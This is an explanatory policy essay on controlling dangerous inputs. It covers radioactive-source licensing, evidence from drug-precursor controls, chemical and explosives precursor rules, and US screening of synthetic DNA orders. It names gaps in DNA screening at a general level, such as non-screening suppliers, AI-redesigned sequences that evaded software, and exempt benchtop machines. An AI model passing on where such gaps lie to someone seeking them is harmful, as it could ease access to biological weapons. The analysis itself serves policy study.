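NRC and GAO disagree mainly about what harm to count. NRC bases its security rules on how many people radiation would quickly kill or severely injure. By that standard a dirty bomb is a modest threat, because experts GAO consulted thought such casualties unlikely even from a large quantity of material. GAO is more concerned with evacuation, cleanup and unusable property. Sandia National Laboratories estimated in 2017 and 2018 that a dirty bomb made with either category 1 or category 3 material could cause $24 billion to $30 billion in damage and economic losses. A 2019 accident in Seattle partly supports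 GAO's concern. A subcontractor breached a radioactive source at a medical research building, releasing less than a category 3 quantity. The building stayed closed until April 2021, and the accident cost $156 million in total.

NRC has answered that an attack is unlikely and that its present rules are sufficient. In correspondence with GAO, it also rejected the idea of protecting some category 3 material at a level similar to category 2. NRC staff concluded in 2017 that the risk did not justify the cost of tracking category 3 sources and licences centrally. They estimated that cost at about $11 million initially and $1.7 million a year afterwards (in 2023 dollars), shared among NRC, the states and industry.

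By those numbers, the tracking would cost about $28 million over ten years. If an attack would cost $24 billion, the system would pay for itself by lowering the chance of an attack in that decade by about 0.12 percentage points. Nobody knows whether it would do that much, but the threshold is low enough that NRC's conclusion depends heavily on leaving economic damage out of the calculation.

The gap GAO found in 2022 was still open in March 2026, when GAO listed both of its 2022 recommendations as unimplemented. NRC had postponed tests of features that would make its licences harder to forge, and expected to finish the work in early 2027. In June, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to the NRC chairman, reported that NRC had implemented none of its priority recommendations since May 2025. The same letter shows that NRC had implemented all the recommendations GAO made five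 years earlier, so the agency does not simply ignore its auditors, but it appears to disagree with them about this particular risk.

NRC has meanwhile proposed to loosen some rules for the more dangerous material. An executive order of May 2025 told it to revise its regulations wholesale, and in April 2026 it published *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (NRC, 2026). Under the proposal, licence holders would no longer have to repeat background checks every ten years on staff with unescorted access, and security refresher training would take place every three years instead of annually. NRC reasons that no repeat check since 2013 has led an employer to withdraw anyone's access. This may mean the checks are redundant, or that people with something to hide leave before the check is due. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists March 31,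 2027 as the date for the final rule.

### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

A covert test can show whether a check stops a given buyer, but not whether the check reduces the harm the law is meant to prevent. The best evidence on that comes from controls on precursors, the chemicals that producers turn into illegal drugs.

The usual precursors of methamphetamine, a synthetic stimulant, are ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of cold and asthma medicines. Making the drug from them takes little equipment, but making the precursors takes a large and complex industrial process, so only a few manufacturers do it. An input that is cheap and legal in a pharmacy may therefore still have a chokepoint earlier in its supply chain.

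In mid-1995 the US government acted against suppliers whose chemicals were reaching illegal laboratories. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared records from before and after the intervention, a design called an interrupted time series. If a trend that has been steady for years changes suddenly just as a government acts, the action is a likely cause, provided nothing else changed at the same time.

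| Measure | Change after the intervention | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | From 90% to 20% | Near its old level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Down 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Down 35% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Down 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |

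Methamphetamine use among people arrested also fell, by 55 percent. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially, although many people blame the drug for both.

Dobkin and Nicosia attribute the success to the small number of firms that distributed the precursors. When the government removed a large supplier, the others could not quickly replace its supply. They think the market recovered because producers eventually found suitable substitutes. The law had created the scarcity, so it lasted only until producers found sources the law did not cover.

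Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, describe this intervention and a heroin shortage in Australia as probably the largest and most abrupt falls in drug supply in any developed country in forty years. They wanted to know the effect of a typical control, which cuts supply much less.

### Pharmacy laws and imported supply

Congress tightened its precursor laws several times between 1988 and 2000. Each law left some products uncovered, and producers turned to those. By the early 2000s many small American laboratories were using ordinary cold medicine, so the states began to restrict its sale. Thirty-five states passed laws between 2004 and 2006 that limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep the medicine out of reach. Most of these states also required customers to show identification, and 24 required shops to keep a logbook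 of buyers. Federal rules extended similar limits to the whole country in 2006.

Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that already had a law in a given month with states that did not. They adjusted for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes, and each state's own trend. This is stronger than a before-and-after comparison because a national change in the drug market would show up in both groups.

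The laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by an estimated 36 percent. The effect was largest among small laboratories, so total domestic production fell less, by about 25 percent. The researchers found no rise in the drug's price after adjusting for quality. They also found no significant change in positive drug tests at workplaces and hospitals, or in arrests for possession or sale.

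They infer that users switched to methamphetamine from elsewhere, which fits official reports that imports from Mexico were rising at the time. Consumption may have changed without being detected, and the workplace data ended in April 2006, before the laws in the late-adopting states had been in force for a full year. But since neither price nor consumption changed noticeably, any effect on use was probably small.

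The laws changed where people made methamphetamine more than how much of it people used, but they still did some good. Home laboratories produce toxic waste and can injure people nearby, so closing a third of them is worthwhile even if nobody stops taking the drug.

### Which precursor controls worked

In 2025 Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray reviewed the research in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* They searched 13 databases and found 26 studies that met their standards, 20 of them from the United States. The studies evaluated 37 interventions, nearly all against methamphetamine and a few against cocaine and heroin. The reviewers judged 14 interventions effective and 23 ineffective.

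| Where the intervention acted | Interventions | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Retail sales | 25 | 7 |
| Closure of a company that diverted chemicals | 2 | 2 |

These counts make the retail controls look more effective than they were, because an intervention could qualify by reducing the number of laboratories even if price and consumption stayed the same. In 2010, for example, Mississippi began requiring a prescription for cold medicine containing the precursors. Police found at least 50 percent fewer laboratories afterwards, but the price of methamphetamine did not change. Oregon had introduced the same requirement in 2006 with no detectable effect even on the number of laboratories, apparently because earlier rules had left so few of them.

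The 23 failures had three main causes. Some rules covered chemicals that producers were not using. A 2005 American rule on chemical mixtures had no effect on heroin, probably because heroin producers seldom used the mixtures, though it may have blocked an alternative they would have wanted later. Other rules, including most retail limits, hindered small producers but not large ones, which do not buy their ingredients at pharmacies.

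The remaining failures occurred because suppliers found new sources or routes. Giommoni and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Freylejer and Orr, who estimated that American precursor controls raised the cost of producing methamphetamine in the United States by between 114 and 190 percent. Imports from Mexico, which acted as the second route in the earlier chain calculation, gained market share and cancelled between 62 and 83 percent of the rise in street price that the controls would otherwise have caused.

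Precursor controls can also change who runs the drug trade. The Czech Republic tightened its precursor rules in 2009, when small producers dominated its methamphetamine market. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) found no clear effect on total arrests or non-fatal poisonings, but organized crime and foreign nationals became more involved. Giommoni and colleagues report that methamphetamine in the United States became purer after two sets of Canadian restrictions in 2003, perhaps because sophisticated producers had taken over from small ones. A rule that capable groups can evade more easily than amateurs may leave those groups with less competition.

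Two events in Mexico suggest that choosing the right target matters more than how strict the rule is. In 2007 the authorities closed a company they accused of illegally importing a precursor. Admissions for methamphetamine treatment then fell by 56 percent in Mexico and 48 percent in Texas. In 2008 Mexico banned the precursors for almost all purposes, a much stricter measure on paper. Treatment admissions in Mexico fell by a further 15 percent, but researchers detected no effect in the United States. The ban may have come too late to accomplish much, because the closure had already removed a major source and some producers had changed their methods.

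How long the effects lasted depended on the drug. Controls on methamphetamine precursors mostly worked for four months to two years, although reported use in the United States was still lower seven years after the Mexican closure. The heroin market took two to five years to recover from a 1989 American law. The longest effect in the review followed a 2006 American rule on a chemical used to process cocaine. The price of cocaine doubled, the share of Americans who reported using it in the past month fell by 29 percent, and the market had hardly recovered after at least seven years. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that methamphetamine producers can easily change ingredients and relocate, while cocaine and heroin producers have fewer chemical alternatives and are tied to particular places.

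This explanation fits the general idea of an input barrier well. A legal restriction lasts longest when the restricted good has few substitutes, so even a barrier made by law depends partly on how the technology works.

### Doubts about the cause

The most impressive results deserve some caution. James Cunningham and his collaborators produced 12 of the 26 studies in the review, including most of those on cocaine and heroin. In the first of the 12, Cunningham and a colleague found that hospital admissions for methamphetamine fell sharply after the American rules of 1989, 1995 and 1997. In their reply, *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, the drug policy specialists Reuter and Caulkins (2003) accepted that precursor rules can affect the market, but asked whether other evidence supported the finding.

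One of their comparisons uses national counts of mentions of each drug in emergency department records. They compared the change for methamphetamine in the year after each rule with the change for a group of other drugs, including cocaine, heroin and marijuana.

| Rule | Methamphetamine | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | −40% | −25% |
| 1995 | −31% | +6% |
| 1997 | −33% | +4% |

Emergency visits for every drug were falling in 1989, so some of the apparent success of that year's methamphetamine precursor rule probably had other causes. In August 1989, traffickers assassinated the leading candidate for the Colombian presidency, and the American and Colombian governments responded with a large campaign against cocaine. Nobody has fully explained why heroin and marijuana visits also fell, but a methamphetamine precursor rule cannot be the reason.

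On this measure the 1997 rule looks as effective as the 1995 one, but other indicators don't support that. After the 1995 rule, positive drug tests fell among people arrested in the five cities with the most methamphetamine use. In San Diego, the share of arrested men who tested positive fell from 41 percent in 1994 to 29 percent in 1996. After the 1997 rule, positive tests fell in only one of the five cities. A national estimate of new users showed no drop after any of the three rules.

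The case for 1995 is the strongest, though even here the sources conflict on price. Reuter and Caulkins found no increase that year in the official national figures, whereas Dobkin and Nicosia later found that the price had tripled. A spike that lasted only four months may be hard to see in national figures. Dobkin and Nicosia also found that several measures moved together, and Giommoni and colleagues note that hospital admissions for marijuana, cocaine and heroin did not fall with those for methamphetamine. A general crackdown on drugs would probably have affected admissions for all four.

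In *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, Giommoni and his colleagues (2024) reviewed all twelve of the Cunningham team's studies. They call the studies one of the most substantial contributions in the field, but find that the team sometimes assumed too quickly when a rule should take effect, did not explain why similar rules differed in impact, and neglected other explanations for sudden changes. The cocaine result, which Caulkins called "unprecedented and wholly unanticipated", is the hardest to accept without more evidence. It can be tested, because Europe's cocaine also comes from South America. If the 2006 rule disrupted production there, European prices should have risen at about the same time, and Giommoni and his colleagues propose that researchers check whether they did.

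None of the 26 studies looked closely at how strictly governments enforced the rules, so it is unclear whether the successful controls were better designed or just better enforced. The evidence is also dated, as the most recent intervention took place in 2010 and no study that met the reviewers' standards covers fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind many recent American overdose deaths. Since 2010, chemists have begun to design precursors that fall outside the control lists. Brookings (2024) warns that synthetic drugs are harder to control than plant-based drugs because they have many possible substitutes, and that the federal government makes little effort to collect the market data needed to judge whether its policies work.

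### The costs to lawful users

Even a control that works may impose burdens that outweigh its benefits. Reuter and Caulkins point out that nobody had measured the burden of the precursor rules on firms, or the loss to patients when useful medicines become harder to buy. The later pharmacy laws affected far more people. Customers buying restricted cold medicines had to ask at the counter and often show identification, and shops had to store the medicines securely and keep records.

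The comparison also depends on timing, because the benefit of a precursor rule tends to be largest in the first months and then fade as producers adapt, while pharmacists must keep filling in logbooks for as long as the law is in force. Reuter and Caulkins therefore want researchers to add up the whole effect over time and not just report its peak. If hospital admissions fell by half immediately after the 1995 shortage began and then recovered in a straight line over 18 months, the intervention prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions, which is a substantial benefit but much less than "admissions halved" might suggest.

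Closing a company that diverts chemicals is attractive because it places almost no burden on honest buyers, and both closures in the review worked. But the authorities must first find a large diverter, and record-keeping rules are one way they do so. Part of a licence system's value may therefore come from the investigations it makes possible. The studies of individual rules cannot separate the effect of those investigations from the effect of the rules themselves.

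### From drug markets to weapons

Governments use precursor controls against both chemical weapons and homemade bombs. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into three schedules according to the danger they pose and how much industry uses them. Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no peaceful use, while companies make some Schedule 3 chemicals in very large amounts. Member states must declare relevant plants, admit international inspectors and restrict trade with countries outside the treaty. The convention also bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not, so substituting an unlisted ingredient does not make a chemical weapon lawful. Routine inspections, however, concentrate on the listed chemicals and the plants most likely to make them.

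The European Union regulates explosives precursors at the point of sale. A regulation that took effect in 2021 bars the public from buying certain chemicals above set concentrations, although a country can license some exceptions. Businesses must report suspicious transactions to the authorities within 24 hours. The regulation replaced one from 2013, which EU lawmakers thought had helped but was too weak.

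The drug studies are an imperfect guide to what these rules achieve, because drug markets differ from weapons plots in ways that could make controls on weapons either more or less effective. Drug producers sell to the same customers repeatedly, and their profits pay for adaptation. When an ingredient disappears, whoever replaces it first can sell at the higher price, and others soon copy the solution. Someone planning a single attack has no such income and few chances to learn from mistakes. Weapons controls aimed at individuals and small groups may therefore hold for longer than the recovery times of four to eighteen months in the 1995 case suggest.

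The pharmacy laws may also be more relevant to weapons than their effect on drug use suggests. They failed to reduce consumption because users could buy methamphetamine from other producers. A person who wants a bomb usually has to build it or find an accomplice, and searching for a supplier risks exposing the plot. The 36 percent fall in laboratories is therefore the more relevant figure, since it measures how many small producers a retail rule stopped. But almost two-thirds of the laboratories remained, and many of the producers who stopped may have done so because buying the drug was easier.

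Other differences favour the attacker. Halving the supply of a drug for a year keeps many people out of hospital that year, even if the market then recovers completely. A plotter can wait for the shortage to end, so the delay saves lives only if the police find the plot in the meantime or the plotter gives up. A precursor rule that stops half of all drug shipments is a considerable achievement, but someone planning a mass-casualty attack may need to succeed only once.

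A state with a chemical industry can make its own precursors, just as it can build its own centrifuges. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the treaty's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons in 2017. The schedules can make such a programme harder to supply and easier to expose, but inspectors can't use them to stop a government that is willing to break the treaty.

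Measuring the effect of weapons controls is much harder than measuring the effect of drug controls, because attacks are rare. If a country suffered two bombings a year and a new rule cut the number to one, researchers would need about twenty years of records from before the rule and another twenty from after it to have a good chance of distinguishing the improvement from luck. Long before then, other things would have changed, including the groups involved and the work of the police.

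Covert tests avoid this problem because testers can measure how often a check fails without waiting for an attack. A regulator could place several dozen test orders a year with different sellers, publish the failure rate, and see whether it falls after the rules change. GAO published tests of NRC licensing in 2007, 2016 and 2022, and the last two included six attempts in total.

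## Synthetic DNA: screening a cheap and useful input

An American laboratory can buy synthetic DNA without a licence, although a hospital needs one to hold a radioactive source for treating cancer. Companies sell synthetic DNA online, and for most of the industry's history each company has decided for itself whether to check its customers and their orders. Governments are now trying to make those checks compulsory without making DNA harder to get for the scientists who depend on it.

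DNA stores genetic information as a long string of chemical letters called nucleotides. To make synthetic DNA, a company builds a molecule to match a sequence in a computer file, so the customer needs no sample from a living thing. *Double-Edged DNA*, an early essay on the risks in Issues in Science and Technology, describes ordering a gene over the internet as "quite straightforward". A typical gene-length order costs between $70 and $210, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide that staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wrote for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Microbiologists spent $300,000 building a poliovirus genome from scratch in 2002, and the same genetic material would now cost less than $1,000.

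Most laboratories buy long DNA because making it accurately takes sophisticated chemistry and quality control. About 200 companies sell gene-length DNA, a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and 11 percent in the European Union. These companies are a chokepoint because the skill to make long DNA is somewhat scarce. But they can fill a harmful order as cheaply as a harmless one, so the DNA itself is scarce only if rules limit whom they serve and what they make.

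Doctors use synthetic DNA in personalized cancer treatments, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used it to build a copy of the Ebola virus to test treatments sooner. Someone with enough laboratory skill could also use it to build or alter a dangerous virus. IFP knows of no case of anyone using synthetic DNA to make a biological weapon. But Sentinel Bio and its research partners compared more than 200 points at which a government might interrupt such a project, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found synthetic DNA the most promising. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires it, and unlike an order for pipettes, an order for synthetic DNA shows which sequence the customer wants as well as who the customer is.

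### How screening works

To screen an order, a company first uses software to compare the requested sequence with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Gammack, who runs a synthesis company, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if the software finds a match, companies investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

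The customer check resembles the end-use check in an export licence, except that the seller does it and usually no official sees the order. The seller's staff look at the customer's publications and employer and check sanctions lists. A virologist who has published on a pathogen for years may have a good reason to order part of its genome. The same order from a company with no website and no scientific staff would need a much better explanation.

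Comparing sequences is cheap, and IFP points out that free software can do it, but the staff time that screening requires is expensive. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, explained in a KPBS report (2019) that the price of genes kept falling while the cost of screening stayed roughly fixed, because each near-match takes up the time of a highly paid employee. In a study that IFP cites, checking one customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI, which was at least as accurate. For a new customer placing a $70 order, the human check would add 20 percent to the price and the AI-assisted check less than 2 percent. Checking regular customers costs less because the company does not have to investigate them from scratch each time.

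### Judging a sequence by what it does

For most of the past two decades, American guidance has used a "best match" rule to identify sequences of concern. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's guide to the 2024 federal rules, a sequence was of concern if its closest match in the database belonged to a pathogen or toxin on a government control list, unless it was identical to a sequence in an unregulated organism.

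The rule was easy to automate, but some scientists thought it too crude. Companies in the industry's consortium had a person review the whole list of close matches, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The government acknowledged the criticism in 2010 but replied that it would be hard to write clear and consistent criteria for sending an order to a human reviewer.

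Judging sequences by resemblance leads to both false alarms and missed threats. Dangerous bacteria have many genes that do ordinary work in the cell, and an order for one of these may cause a false alarm. A harmful gene may come from an organism that no list includes, or from no organism at all, since AI now helps scientists design sequences that look less and less like anything in nature. IFP reports that researchers found screening worked less well on sequences redesigned by AI, and that developers have since patched the software.

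A standard based on function classifies sequences by whether they could do something dangerous, wherever they came from. That is closer to what governments want to know, but it is much harder to apply, because scientists cannot yet reliably tell what an unfamiliar sequence does from reading it. Companies that have to guess will turn away good customers if they are too cautious, and if they are too lax they may let a dangerous order through and may be punished for it once screening becomes law. They have asked governments for nearly twenty years to specify which sequences to control. A voluntary body, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, has tried to provide that guidance and has so far categorized more than 1.1 million sequences by risk.

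American rules were due to switch from screening sequences by resemblance to screening them by function on October 13, 2026. Eleven days earlier, Ram (2026) warned in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued the guidance companies needed to apply the new standard. Under the national policy that followed in November, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, will maintain both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. Companies will therefore no longer each have to decide what counts as dangerous.

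### Two decades of voluntary rules

Private organizations began developing screening software in the mid-2000s, after the poliovirus experiment showed what gene synthesis could do. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes everything since as a series of reactive steps by companies and the federal government. Leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members in the United States, Europe, Britain and China agree to follow a common screening protocol.

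*Double-Edged DNA* made a reasonable early case for voluntary guidelines backed by government rather than regulation, arguing that regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change when technology moves quickly. The US government took this approach. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) released a draft in November 2009, received 22 individual responses, and published *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) the following October. The revised version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), set baseline standards for the industry and added best practices for everyone else involved. ("Nucleic acids" means DNA and its chemical relative RNA.) According to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, the revision asked customers to keep records when they passed on sequences of concern,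 and asked makers of synthesis machines to check their buyers.

Companies that screen voluntarily pay for a benefit that goes to everyone else. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means refusing a sale, so a company that skips it may win business from one that doesn't. Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system" and wants Congress to replace it with enforceable national standards. A company asking for regulation may hope that the rules will burden its competitors more than itself, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists capture of the regulator by industry among the risks. In this case, though, the companies' complaint is consistent with the economic incentives. Misused DNA is also hard to trace to its maker when nobody has kept records, so a careless company has little reason to fear the consequences.

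As a partial remedy, Gronvall suggested in 2019 that the government could require all federally funded researchers to buy from companies that follow the guidelines. Screening would then win companies customers instead of losing them. The White House adopted this idea in April 2024, when it issued the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) under President Biden's executive order on AI. The framework made buying from companies that screen a condition of federal life sciences funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. But companies only had to attest that they screened, and nobody verified it.

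On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came 15 months after the order's deadline. In June 2026, before it appeared, a group of scientists, technology executives and former officials published an open letter asking Congress to require screening and recordkeeping, as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and the Nobel laureate David Baker, who designs proteins. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, they feared that AI would weaken a barrier that has kept most people from making biological weapons, their lack of knowledge.

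### The policy of November 5, 2026

*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains the new rules, called the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines from certified "Adherent Suppliers".

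To be certified, a supplier must run orders of 50 or more nucleotides through screening software that NIST has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, and keep records for at least eight years. NIST writes the standards and tests both the software and the suppliers with simulated attacks (red-teaming).

Buyers who break the rules can immediately lose their funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Universities therefore have a strong reason to monitor what their laboratories order.

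*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of an article in *Science*, reports that the requirements take effect in stages over 340 days. That puts full implementation in October 2027. Suppliers cannot use verified software until NIST has verified some, and NIST cannot do so until it has written the standards, so an early delay would hold up everything after it. The government missed its deadlines for both the policy and the October 2026 guidance.

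Experts gave the policy "tempered praise", according to a *Science* summary reprinted in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make DNA harder to misuse and was glad the government had finally begun to act, though he found some of the key wording vague.

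Their main reservation is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from whomever they like. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen them all, but NTI notes that nothing requires it to. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy directly covers university scientists, who already have known employers and biosafety officers. Screening them is useful against a malicious insider, but the policy affects an outsider only if suppliers extend the same checks to everyone, which Esvelt hopes they will do.

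Funding is also a problem. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubts that NIST will get enough to do so much work in so little time. A House bill, H.R. 3029, would authorize $5 million a year for NIST's screening work from 2026 to 2030, according to Congress.wiki, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. Esvelt expects the policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers at research institutions, whose salaries the government does not necessarily pay.

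Gronvall objects more broadly that scientists can modify DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch, so screening leaves other routes to a dangerous pathogen open. She supports screening as one measure among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic. IFP is more enthusiastic about screening but partly agrees. It considers securing collections of live pathogens about as important, because someone who already has a pathogen does not need to build one. In the earlier chain calculation, these collections are a second route past the controlled step, which limits what even perfect screening could achieve.

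### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Researchers do not have to wait for a delivery, but there is also no supplier to inspect the order. If these machines became as good as commercial services and became standard laboratory equipment, a rule that applied only to mail-order companies would cover a shrinking share of the DNA people make. Bostrom's proposal to sell synthesis only through monitored providers was meant to prevent this.

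Few benchtop machines exist so far, and they make shorter sequences than mail-order companies do, but IFP expects both their number and their capabilities to grow. It says designing controls into new machines is far easier than adding them to thousands already in use. Yet according to IFP, nobody in the world was working full-time on securing benchtop machines in June 2026.

The 2024 framework asked manufacturers to check their customers and, from October 13, 2026, to build in the ability to screen sequences, according to compliance advice from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024). The stricter November policy requires new machines to refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorized, and allows only limited offline use, under conditions that NIST has verified. Every use of the machine is then checked, whereas a one-time check on the buyer gives little indication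 of who will use it five years later.

Machines already sold are exempt. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy them back but does not require it, and Gronvall worries that people could misuse the many that remain. The exemption will matter less if the old machines wear out within a few years or new ones quickly surpass them.

### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

The November policy is an executive one, so a later administration can revise it, and it must be reviewed at least every four years. Only legislation could cover the whole American market. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the main Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), in January 2026.

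The bill would apply to everyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, including resellers and foreign companies, regardless of who funds the buyer. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would then have to review them at least every two years. Companies would have to screen orders and customers, and would face audits and red-team tests at random intervals. Companies that failed a test would get a grace period to fix the problem. After that, a court could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company.

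The bill also tries to limit the burden on lawful buyers. Universities and other institutions with good records could get faster reviews, and clearly harmless products would need no customer check. The bill would set up a way for companies to compare suspicious orders without disclosing private information, since a pattern may be visible only in orders placed with several sellers.

The bill as introduced is weaker in two ways than its supporters might want. It sets no period for keeping records, while the November policy requires keeping them for eight years. It also covers only sales to people in the United States, not American companies' sales abroad. NTI wants Congress to cover foreign customers as well.

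| Measure | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US national policy | Recipients of federal life sciences funding and their suppliers | Issued November 5, 2026; full force in October 2027 |
| Senate bill S. 3741 | All sellers to people in the United States | In committee since January 2026 |
| House bill H.R. 10197 | Sellers in interstate and foreign commerce | In committee since August 2026 |
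| California Assembly Bill 1864 | Sellers, within the state | Still a bill in July 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Sellers and users, through guidance | Mandatory screening a stated priority since 2025 |
| European Union, Biotech Act | Sellers | Proposed; no mandate in force in June 2026 |
| New Zealand | Sellers | Legislation introduced by June 2026 |

PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) gives the status of the House bill. Both federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes them first. NTI wants their sponsors to combine them and aim for a law early in the next Congress. Gammack credits California for acting but thinks a patchwork of state laws would be hard to administer.

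The British government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* aims to address misuse while encouraging legitimate work. The proposed European Biotech Act is mostly meant to reduce regulation, but it includes screening as a security measure. IFP cites a cost-benefit analysis which found that mandatory screening in Britain would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years. Those figures imply costs of about £60 million a year. The benefit is much less certain than the cost because it depends on an assumed chance of a man-made pandemic, which cannot be estimated from past attacks.

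### How often providers miss dangerous orders

Screening software performs well when researchers test it by itself. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues sent the developers of several tools a set of sequences without revealing which ones were of concern. Every tool flagged more than 95 percent of the sequences it should have flagged and classified more than 97 percent of the whole set correctly. When the tools disagreed about a sequence, it was usually because one differed from the rest in its method or its definition of a sequence of concern.

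Tests of the companies have gone worse. According to IFP, a 2025 study suggested that many providers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Other specialists disputed its methods, but IFP says that several unpublished studies, developed with help from industry and governments, confirmed that screening across the industry is too weak to stop a determined buyer. Tests after the 2024 framework found that some companies that claimed to screen did not do it well enough. Sentinel Bio's staff once received a short fragment of a dangerous virus's genome at a shared office, and the seller asked no questions. A fragment is not a virus, but the seller should still have asked about the order.

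The two sets of results are compatible because a good screening tool cannot help if a company never runs it, and a flagged order may still ship if an employee accepts a poor explanation. Better software alone would leave much of the problem unsolved. In GAO's tests of radioactive-source licensing, an official similarly believed the investigators' assurances without checking them.

The size of the problem is hard to judge. IFP's summary gives no failure rate, and the studies that would confirm it are secret, partly to avoid revealing which companies are easy to deceive. Its writers helped with one of those studies and have read evidence from two others, so they know more than most outsiders, but their organization also funds work on screening. NIST, which now has a duty to red-team suppliers, could settle the question by publishing one overall failure rate for the companies it tests, without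 naming them.

### What a reliable barrier would look like

IFP proposes four goals for 2030, which *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) repeated in November. More than 80 percent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines should screen both orders and customers. Ninety percent of providers should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic red-team tests. Honest customers should still get DNA cheaply and easily. Dishonest customers should be unable to tell which companies might let an order through.

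The 80 percent figure comes partly from a model that Sentinel Bio built with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande. In the model, a malicious buyer may give up before ordering, find a company that does not screen, or get past the checks of one that does. If a company catches the attempt, it may report the buyer to the police. A buyer who is neither arrested nor discouraged tries again. In this model, raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent makes almost no difference, and the benefit grows quickly only after 50 or 60 percent.

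A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose the buyer chooses companies at random, screening catches 90 percent of bad orders at the companies that use it, and half of all blocked attempts end with the buyer arrested or giving up. The last figure is invented.

| Companies that screen | Chance that one order succeeds | Chance that the buyer eventually succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 95% |
| 20% | 82% | 90% |
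| 50% | 55% | 71% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% |
| 90% | 19% | 32% |

Raising screening coverage from 10 to 20 percent lowers the buyer's eventual chance of success by 5 points, while raising it from 80 to 90 percent lowers that chance by 12. The chance also depends heavily on what happens after a refusal. At 80 percent coverage, if nobody reports blocked orders and the buyer never gives up, the buyer is certain to succeed eventually. If nine in ten blocked attempts end the project, the chance falls to 30 percent. Reporting to the police may therefore matter as much as the refusal, and the requirement to report flagged orders may be one of the most valuable parts of the November policy.

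These figures leave out people who never try because they fear getting caught. IFP thinks this deterrent effect could be large and compares it with that of LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. In American cities where LoJack was introduced, car theft fell sharply although fewer than 2 percent of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars did. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a car thief steals many cars and will probably take one with a transmitter sooner or later, while someone planning a single attack may place few orders. A company's sales practices are also harder to hide than a transmitter.

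Certification makes it even harder to hide which companies don't screen. IFP advises against publishing lists of companies that screen, because readers could also use them to identify those that don't. But federally funded researchers can follow the November policy only if they can find out which suppliers are certified. A law covering every seller would remove this conflict, because a company's absence from the list would no longer suggest that it could legally skip screening. This is a stronger reason for legislation than fairness to the companies that already screen.

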